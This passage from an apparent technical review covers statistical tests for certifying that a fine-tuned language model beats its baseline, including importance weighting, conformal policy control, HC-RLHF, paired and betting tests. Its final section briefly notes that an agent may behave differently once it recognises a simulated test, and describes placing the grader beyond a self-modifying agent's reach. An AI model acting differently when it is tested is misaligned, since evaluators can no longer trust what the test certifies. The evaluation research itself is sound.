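The no-harm guarantee is asymptotic. As the log grows and the list of N values stays fixed, the probability of choosing an N that is worse than the baseline falls to at most δ, but the theorem doesn't bound this probability for a log of any particular size. Because the weights have a known cap, a tester could get a finite-sample guarantee by applying an empirical Bernstein bound to the weighted rewards and dividing δ among the eight values of N. With about 4,000 prompts and a constant of 0.5 subtracted from the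 rewards, this bound would subtract up to about 0.07 from the estimated gain at N = 8, which is usable, but could subtract more than 1 at N = 256.

Schweisthal and colleagues found a similar loss of precision at large N in a simulation with 4,096 logged records, 24 possible actions and a scoring function that overrates eight rare, bad actions. The 95% confidence interval for the candidate's reward was 0.052 wide at N = 8 and 0.455 wide at N = 256, and contained the true value about 94% of the time in both cases. At N = 256, a candidate would therefore need a gain of roughly 0.2 to pass. Intervals based on the reward predictions alone were less than 0.005 wide and never contained the true value. The best choice here was N = 8, with a gain of 0.071. With a worse reward predictor, the fallback rule typically chose N = 4 and gained 0.067, whereas always using N = 256 lost 0.388.

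The more realistic test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses to each problem from three small language models and scored them with two reward models, OASST and Skywork. They used 3,500 problems to fit the reward predictor, 3,973 to choose N, and 1,319 others to measure the accuracy of the chosen N. In each of 100 runs, they revealed the correctness of one randomly chosen response per problem and treated the other 511 as unrated. The harm rate is the share of runs in which the chosen N was less accurate than the baseline, so it measures false passes:

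| Baseline and scoring model | Gain from always using N = 256 (percentage points) | Gain with fallback, doubly robust (harm rate) | Gain with fallback, weights only (harm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | 23.71 | 20.57 (0%) | 16.17 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 15.92 | 14.12 (0%) | 8.86 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | 3.11 | 2.23 (0%) | 0.38 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | 4.23 | 3.98 (0%) | 3.25 (0%) |
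| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.51 | −0.05 (12%) | 0.01 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.50 | −0.19 (14%) | 0.00 (1%) |

In the last row, every N above 1 makes the model worse. Choosing the N with the highest estimated reward did harm in 73% of runs with the doubly robust estimator and in 77% with weights alone. The fallback rule cut these rates to 14% and 1%, but 14% is still almost three times the permitted 5%.

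The excess probably comes from the largest values of N. At N = 256, the effective sample size was about 25 out of 3,973, and for this model the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. When the reward predictor is usually right, 25 effective records may include none of its rare large errors, which makes the standard error too small. Adding N = 512 to the list raised the harm rate from 14% to 33%. A developer can therefore make the certificate more reliable by leaving large values of N off the list before looking at the data, or by using weights alone and accepting smaller gains.

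### Capping a fine-tuned model

A developer can also impose a cap on a model that has already been fine-tuned. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, replace the fine-tuned model's probability c(y | x) with one proportional to

min(c(y | x), β · b(y | x)),

where β is an adjustable limit. To sample from this policy, the system generates a response with the fine-tuned model and accepts it with probability min(1, β/w). If it rejects the response, it tries again. When β is small, it is more efficient to generate with the baseline and accept with probability min(1, w/β).

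The real cap is higher than β, because the remaining probabilities must be scaled up to sum to one. If ψ is their sum before scaling, the largest possible weight is β/ψ. For a fine-tuned model with K = 10, the normal approximation gives ψ = 0.066 at β = 8. The system then needs about 15 attempts per response, and the real cap is about 120. At K = 100, it would need hundreds of billions of attempts.

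Prinster and colleagues choose β from the baseline's logs, using a loss between 0 and 1, such as whether a response breaks a rule. The user sets α, the highest acceptable average loss, which the baseline must already meet. The procedure starts with a very small β, which reproduces the baseline, and increases it in steps. At each step it computes a weighted average of the logged losses and one imaginary response, which has the largest weight and the worst possible loss. It stops before this average exceeds α.

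Their theorem holds for logs of any size. The deployed policy's average loss is at most

α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one logged record replaces another. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The result is an average over all the logs that the developer might have collected, so it doesn't limit the probability that one particular log leads to a bad choice. It also assumes exact weights, while the implementation approximates them and estimates the largest weight from samples.

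The theorem limits a loss but doesn't certify an improvement. If the loss is failure on the task and α is the baseline's failure rate, the theorem can show at most that the new policy is hardly worse than the baseline on average. Prinster and colleagues similarly distinguish certification, which accepts or rejects a given model, from regulation, which alters a model until its risk is acceptable. A developer could combine the two by choosing β on one part of the log and running a certified improvement test on the rest, but the test would need an estimate of ψ for every prompt.

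The experiments are far from ordinary language model use. The one on medical questions didn't regulate a policy at all. It applied a related method to filter out doubtful claims from answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had already written. Three others did regulate a whole policy:

- In active learning, the policy chose which records to label next, and the method kept the rate of rule violations at the target of 20%.
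- In an optimisation task with two numerical inputs, it kept violations below a target of 40%.
- In sequence design, a 14-million-parameter language model wrote sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32 symbols. Without control, more than 80% of the sequences soon became invalid. Moderate control reduced this and slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

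Of these, only sequence design uses a language model as the policy, and its 32-token sequences are too short for small differences between models to add up much. At 0.01 nats per token, K would be 0.32, compared with 10 for a 1,000-token response.

### Blending the baseline and the candidate

A simpler idea is to use the fine-tuned model for only a share a of responses and the baseline for the rest. The blend's weight for a response is

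1 − a + a · w,

so it differs from 1 by a · (w − 1). Each record's contribution to the estimated gain is therefore a times what it was for the fine-tuned model alone. The estimated gain and its standard error both shrink by the factor a, and so does the lower bound. If the bound was below zero before, it still is, and the test accepts the blend exactly when it would have accepted the fine-tuned model.

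The effective sample size is a misleading measure of the test's power for blends. At K = 2, a blend with a = 0.1 raises the effective sample size of a log of 10,000 responses from about 180 to about 6,500, but the test is no more likely to detect an improvement, because the gain to be detected is also ten times smaller.

Blending limits how much worse than the baseline a policy can be. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a blend with a = 0.1 can be at most 0.1 worse. Prinster and colleagues suggest blending for another purpose, adding a small share of the baseline so that the new policy can still produce everything the baseline can.

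Blending the two models' probabilities at every token has a different effect, because it moves each token's ratio closer to 1 before the ratios are multiplied. In the 10% example, a blend with a = 0.1 has token ratios of 1.01 and 0.99, and the mean squared weight at 1,000 tokens falls from 21,000 to 1.1. If the gain shrinks only about tenfold, it becomes much easier to detect, but the developer is then certifying a much smaller update.

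### Capping every token

A developer could guarantee a whole-response cap without rejecting any responses by capping each token ratio. For a cap of 8 over 1,000 tokens, no token ratio may exceed 8^(1/1,000), or about 1.002. A token with a probability of 0.5 could then rise to at most 0.501.

This leaves room for one kind of large improvement. Suppose the baseline has a 0.2% chance of making a fatal slip at each token, so that about one 1,000-token response in eight is free of them. A candidate can eliminate these slips by raising the probability of every other token by about 0.2%, which increases the success rate from about one in eight to 100%. But a candidate can't improve by opening with a different method of solving the problem, because this would require a large ratio at one position.

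A running budget is more flexible because the candidate could use large ratios anywhere in the response, as long as the prefix weight never exceeded 8. Once the weight reached 8, the candidate would have to copy the baseline for the rest of the response. At 0.01 nats per token, a typical response would use up the budget after about 200 tokens.

### Certifiability and capability

Sampling from a candidate whose weights are capped at B is equivalent to filtering the baseline's responses. A system could generate a response with the baseline, accept it with probability w/B, where w is the response's weight, and otherwise try again. The accepted responses would follow the candidate's distribution exactly, and each would take B attempts on average. The candidate can therefore do only what the baseline already does within about B attempts, given a good enough way to choose among them.

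Fine-tuning that teaches a new skill falls outside this limit. If the baseline solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts and the candidate solves it half the time, some weights must be at least 5,000. A log of 10,000 responses to such problems would contain about one success, which is too little evidence for any test based on the log.

Smaller improvements don't need large weights in principle. Going from a 40% success rate to 60% requires a cap of only 1.5 if the candidate makes every correct response 1.5 times as likely. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes wording, length and style, and these changes multiply in the weight even if they don't affect the reward. Best-of-N avoids this because it changes only which of the baseline's responses the user gets, but it has to generate N responses for each one it returns.

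## Testing the candidate on newly generated responses

The test needs importance weights only because it evaluates the candidate on text that another model wrote. In advertising or medical dosing, using another policy's data is hard to avoid, since trying out a bad policy costs money or injures patients. But a developer can usually run a language model on thousands of prompts before any user sees it. If the candidate writes the test responses itself, every weight is 1, and the certified improvement test becomes an ordinary comparison of two averages.

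### How many fresh responses are enough

With an error rate of 5% and 80% power, a one-sided test of a gain G needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · σ² / G² ≈ 6.2 · σ² / G²

independent observations, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation. Response length, vocabulary size and the whole-response KL, K, don't appear in the formula. Long responses take more computation to generate and more time to grade, but a candidate with K = 100 needs no more of them than one with K = 1.

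Suppose raters compare the candidate's response with the baseline's on each prompt, and the true win rate is 52%. The gain over an even split is 0.02 and σ is about 0.5, so the test needs about 3,900 comparisons. If raters declare ties half the time, and each tie counts as half a win, σ² falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and the test needs about 1,900 comparisons.

Success rates benefit even more from using the same prompts for both models. If the baseline solves 50% of problems and the candidate 52%, and each model gets its own random set of prompts, the two variances add up to 0.5 and each model needs about 7,700 prompts. On shared prompts, a problem that both models solve or both fail contributes zero to the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that for two equally accurate models the variance per prompt is then just the flip rate, the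 share of prompts on which exactly one model succeeds. For compressed versions of a model this is around 10%, so the variance is a fifth of the unpaired one:

| Observation | Variance | Needed for a gain of 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, separate prompts for each model | 0.5 | 1,200 per model | 7,700 per model | 31,000 per model |
| Preference between two responses, no ties | 0.25 | 620 | 3,900 | 15,500 |
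| Success, same prompts, flip rate 10% | 0.1 | 250 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

Pairing helps because some prompts are easy and others hard. If both models had a 50% chance on every prompt, the flip rate would be 50% and pairing would not reduce the sample size needed. If both had a 95% chance on half of the prompts and 5% on the rest, the flip rate would be 9.5%. A fine-tuned model may flip more often than a compressed one, so a developer should measure the rate in a small pilot before fixing the sample size.

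For right-or-wrong rewards, the test can be exact. Count the prompts that only the candidate solved and those that only the baseline solved. If the candidate is no better, each of these disagreements favours it with a probability of at most one half, so the tester can compare the candidate's wins with the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses. With 150 disagreements in 1,500 prompts, the candidate has to win at least 86 to pass. This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test from 1947, and it needs no normal approximation and no bounds. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same 2-point gain would take up to 45,000 prompts.

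Kübler and colleagues use the test in the opposite direction, to show that a compressed model has become worse. In one case, a drop of 0.79 percentage points gave a p-value of about 0.00002. But passing such a check doesn't certify that a model is undamaged, because a small test often misses real damage.

### HC-RLHF: a held-out test for fine-tuned models

The best-known attempt to bring the accept-or-refuse template to preference fine-tuning is HC-RLHF, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. It starts from two sets of preference labels, one for which response is more helpful and one for which is more harmful. A reward model learns from the first and a cost model from the second, both with the Bradley-Terry formula. The method then:

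1. splits the data into a training part and a safety part;
2. trains the candidate to maximise the learned reward, with a KL penalty, while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit τ;
3. computes a t-test upper bound on the candidate's average cost from the safety part;
4. returns the candidate if this bound is at or below τ, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

The pessimistic cost estimate in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass in step 3. The estimate is the average cost plus four times the t-test margin for a training batch and twice the margin for the safety set. The added margins compensate for checking the constraint repeatedly on the same data during training, which can make a candidate look safer than it is.

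Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B with HC-RLHF and compared the results with those of Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has the cost limit but no statistical test. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF Llama model more helpful than the Safe RLHF one in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged the HC-RLHF model less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. Both results would pass the exact paired test at 5%, which is evidence about how GPT-4 judges these two trained models.

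To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with resampled training sets of 1,000 records, a limit of τ = 0 and a permitted failure rate of 10%. No run returned an unsafe model, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, just below the permitted rate. A single failure would have raised it to about 15%. The runs are also weak evidence that the safety test would reject an unsafe model, because all 30 candidates were safe and passed it.

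A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 4,000 records for the safety test and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF returned a safe model at all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial at each limit, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate.

### What the HC-RLHF guarantee covers

The theorem limits the probability of returning a model whose average learned cost exceeds τ. True harm may differ from learned cost, and the experiments used the same cost model to decide whether the returned models were safe. A developer would still have to audit the cost model on the candidate's own responses.

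The absolute limit is also a problem because Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training loss that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. Even if zero had a fixed meaning, a candidate could stay under the limit and still be more harmful than the baseline. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but the developer may then go back to a baseline that nobody has tested against the limit.

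The proof also requires the candidate to have generated the test responses, because it treats each score in the safety set as an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average cost. Scores of stored responses from the preference data would reflect the models that generated them, and correcting for that would require the whole-response weights again.

A paired comparison with the baseline fixes most of this. For each of n held-out prompts, the candidate writes a response y and the baseline a response y′, and the tester computes

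d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

The test accepts the candidate if the average of d minus 1.645 · s/√n is above zero, where s is the standard deviation of d. The arbitrary zero point cancels in the difference. With 4,000 prompts, the test detects a gain of 0.04 standard deviations about 80% of the time. If r comes from a learned model, the test still certifies improvement only in the learned reward. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) includes a rule of this form for updates to an automated data analyst, where both versions analyse the same newly simulated datasets.

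A developer who wants more helpfulness and no increase in harm can run one test for each. If the candidate has to pass both, each test can use the full 5% error rate, because a candidate that doesn't meet a requirement gets through only if the test for that requirement wrongly passes it.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

The sample-size formula requires a guess at the gain. If the true gain is larger than the guess, a fixed sample wastes labels, and if it is smaller, the test will probably fail. An anytime-valid test lets us check the results repeatedly and stop at the first success without inflating the error rate, as doing so with a fixed-sample test would.

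*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the simplest version. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at every disagreement, so the wealth grows by 50% if the candidate was right and halves if the baseline was. The test accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20, which takes as few as eight wins in a row. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, these bets don't make money on average, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

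The size of the bet matters a lot. At a flip rate of 10%, a 2-point gain means the candidate wins 60% of disagreements. If each bet is half the current wealth, the wealth grows in the long run only when the candidate wins more than 63%, so here it tends to shrink and the test would usually miss the improvement. With bets of one fifth, the test would need about 150 disagreements on average to detect it, or 1,500 prompts, which is close to what the fixed test needs. Newer methods adjust the bet as results arrive.

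ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on small Qwen2.5 models that repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, using 40 development problems. In one experiment, each run contained a single large real improvement. The usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them brought no gain on a separate set of problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run when no real improvement was available.

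### The cost of human labels

At five minutes each, 3,900 comparisons take 325 hours of raters' time. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this by labelling only prompts on which the two models give different answers. If they give the same answer, the difference in reward is zero whatever the correct answer is. If they disagree on less than 1% of prompts, the candidate's accuracy can't be more than 1 percentage point below the other model's, so a developer can certify that limit without any labels.

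In replays of 785 updates, 56% of harmless updates passed without labels. Those that did need labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when prompts were labelled at random. However, the certificate only means that the candidate is not worse by more than a chosen tolerance. These losses can add up, so 20 updates with a tolerance of 1 point each could lower accuracy by 20 points. The theory also doesn't cover preference labels or judged free text, where two responses almost always differ. Balachandran's language models were classifiers with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

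A learned judge can further reduce the number of labels needed, and the guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use a judge to predict the difference on every prompt in a fixed pool, draw one prompt at a time for human labelling, and use the label to correct the average prediction. Betting tests then decide whether the update improved accuracy by more than a tolerance, worsened it by more than that, or did neither. The correction divides the judge's error on each drawn prompt by the probability of drawing it, which keeps the estimate unbiased however bad the judge is.

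This division is an importance weight, and it can again produce very large weights. This can happen under the usual advice to label the prompts on which the judge is least certain. If the judge is 99% sure that only the candidate is right, the tester almost never labels that prompt, and a label that contradicted the judge would have an enormous weight. The test has to keep its bets small in case this happens. The tester controls the labelling probabilities here, unlike the probabilities in a language model's log. Zhou and colleagues therefore give every prompt a minimum chance of being labelled, which rises in proportion to the largest amount by which the judge could have overestimated the difference on that prompt.

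The experiments replayed four model updates, such as Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions each, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Random labelling without a judge needed 5.4 times as many labels as the proposed method, and concentrating on uncertain prompts needed 9.5 times as many. None of the 9,600 runs reached a wrong verdict. In simulations where the models' final answers differed on 15% of a pool of 3,000 prompts, a decision took 23 to 159 labels.

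The old log can also supply half of each pair. If it contains a rated baseline response to a prompt, only the candidate's response needs a new rating, provided that the candidate didn't train on that prompt and the rating standard hasn't changed. If the developer picked the baseline because it scored best on those same prompts, its score is partly luck, which makes the candidate's gain look smaller. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the exact paired test still keeps its error rate as long as the developer fixed the recipe for the update before seeing the scores. With 256 stored results, a budget of 334 new model runs gives 295 pairs instead of 167. In their two forward-looking benchmarks, though, the extra pairs didn't lead to clearly better decisions than a test that used only new runs with the same budget.

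### Testing many checkpoints

When a developer picks the best of several candidates, the winner may pass the test by luck even if it is no better than the baseline. If 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the baseline and their test errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Splitting the data, as the original procedure does, avoids this. Alternatively, the developer can divide the error rate by the number of candidates. Testing 20 candidates at 0.25% each takes about 2.2 times as many prompts as a single test at 5%, and testing 1,000 takes only about 3.6 times as many. The candidates can all share one test set if the developer trained them before seeing any results from it. If early results influence later candidates, the later tests need new prompts or a method that accounts for the reuse.

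When updates are continual, the number of tests isn't fixed in advance. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the k-th test an error rate of δ/(k(k+1)). These rates add up to δ, so the probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most δ, however many tests are run. With δ = 5%, the twentieth test has an error rate of about 0.012% and needs 3.3 times the data of a 5% test. In their simulation of repeated changes to a numerical solver, accepting every change that scored better on eight sampled tasks led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs.

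Strict error control can stop progress when data are scarce. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared acceptance rules for agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples. Two of the rules limited the chance of any error over the whole run. Across 30 runs each, the rule based on a Bernstein bound accepted no updates, and the rule based on Hoeffding's inequality accepted three. The Hoeffding rule accepted so few partly because, at an error level of 0.05/30 per round, it requires a measured gain of more than 25 points on 200 examples. For right-or-wrong scores, the exact paired test could accept a gain of 5 points at that level if the two versions differed on ten examples and the candidate was right on all ten.

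Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. On average, 2.8% of the updates their rule accepted brought no improvement, compared with 45.6% for a simpler rule that accepts any higher score. The formal guarantee is much weaker. With their settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lower performance by 10 points or more, and it assumes a limit on the bias from reusing validation examples. The average final gains were close, at 24.8 points for their rule and 23.6 for the simpler one. The clearer benefit was stability, since the largest drop during a run averaged 0.05 points with their rule and 5 with the simpler one.

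### Rare failures

An average over a few thousand responses contains almost no information about failures that occur once in 10,000. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 responses therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs. These figures assume that the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the 30,000 trials become 37,500.

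Comparing two rare failure rates is even harder. Suppose the baseline fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts and the candidate fails on 2 in 10,000, with no overlap between the prompts they fail on. Detecting the increase with 80% power takes about 185,000 prompts, each given to both models. An improvement test with 1,500 prompts could easily accept this candidate for being slightly more accurate on ordinary questions. A tester can look for failures more efficiently by choosing risky prompts, but must know how common such prompts are in use to turn the result into an overall rate.

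### Averages that hide harm to some users

A candidate can improve on average while harming particular users. If it raises the success rate by 4 points on 95% of prompts and lowers it by 30 points on the other 5%, the average gain is 2.3 points. A test of 1,500 prompts would include only about 75 prompts on which it does worse.

The developer can test each group of prompts separately if the groups are known in advance. If the candidate must show a certified gain in every group, the individual tests don't need a stricter error rate, but the developer needs much more data because a good candidate has to pass every test. With ten groups, a 2-point gain in each and a 10% flip rate, the developer needs about 33,000 prompts in total for an 80% chance of passing all ten tests.

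Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of prompts that get noticeably worse, which avoids having to name groups. For each prompt, they store a safe response and measure how much fine-tuning lowers its log-probability. In their main experiments, training aims to keep the drop below 0.1 on at least 95% of prompts. This limit applies to the training examples, so it isn't a certificate, but a developer could check it on held-out prompts. If 3% of 1,000 such prompts exceeded the threshold, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true share would be about 3.9%. The measurement is exact for each prompt because the response is fixed, whereas estimating a change in a prompt's success rate would take many generated responses. However, it doesn't show what the candidate would write, since a model can become less likely to give the stored response because it gives a different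 safe one.

### Prompts that change after the test

Every certificate here relies on the assumption that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid refusals. A certified gain of 2 points, for example, would disappear if about 2% of future prompts were of a new kind that the baseline always handles and the candidate never does.

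Recent prompts from real users reduce this risk. The developer can run the candidate on them in the background while users still see the baseline's responses. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) uses such background runs to certify, without labels, that an update changes little outside the area it was meant to change. If no changes occur outside that area, 172 prompts are enough to certify a change rate below 2%, close to the 150 given by the 3/n rule. If the true rate is 1%, the paper's fastest test takes a median of 1,070 prompts. For free text, the developer would first have to define what counts as a change, such as a different final answer or a refusal in place of an answer.

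### Agents whose actions have real effects

Generating a response does no harm if nobody acts on it, but an agent may send emails, buy things or delete files while completing a task, so testing it on real tasks risks harm. Two agents also can't complete the same real task from the same starting point, because the first one changes the situation for the second. The test therefore can't use pairing to reduce the number of samples it needs.

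Suppose the baseline's success rate on live tasks is known to be 50%. Detecting a 2-point improvement would require the candidate to perform about 3,900 live tasks. If the candidate causes serious damage once in 1,000 tasks, the trial should produce about four such incidents. Giving the candidate only 1% of the traffic spreads the incidents over a longer period and leaves time to stop the trial, but certification still requires the same number of tasks.

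A simulated environment allows paired trials without real damage, but the certificate then covers only behaviour in the simulation. The simulation may omit the side effects that matter, and an agent that recognises it may behave differently there. Running the candidate in the background works less well for agents than for chat, because the tester doesn't know how the real system would have responded to the candidate's first proposed action. For agents that can modify their own software, Wu and colleagues place the grader, the test data and the record of error rates already used outside the part of the system that an update can change.
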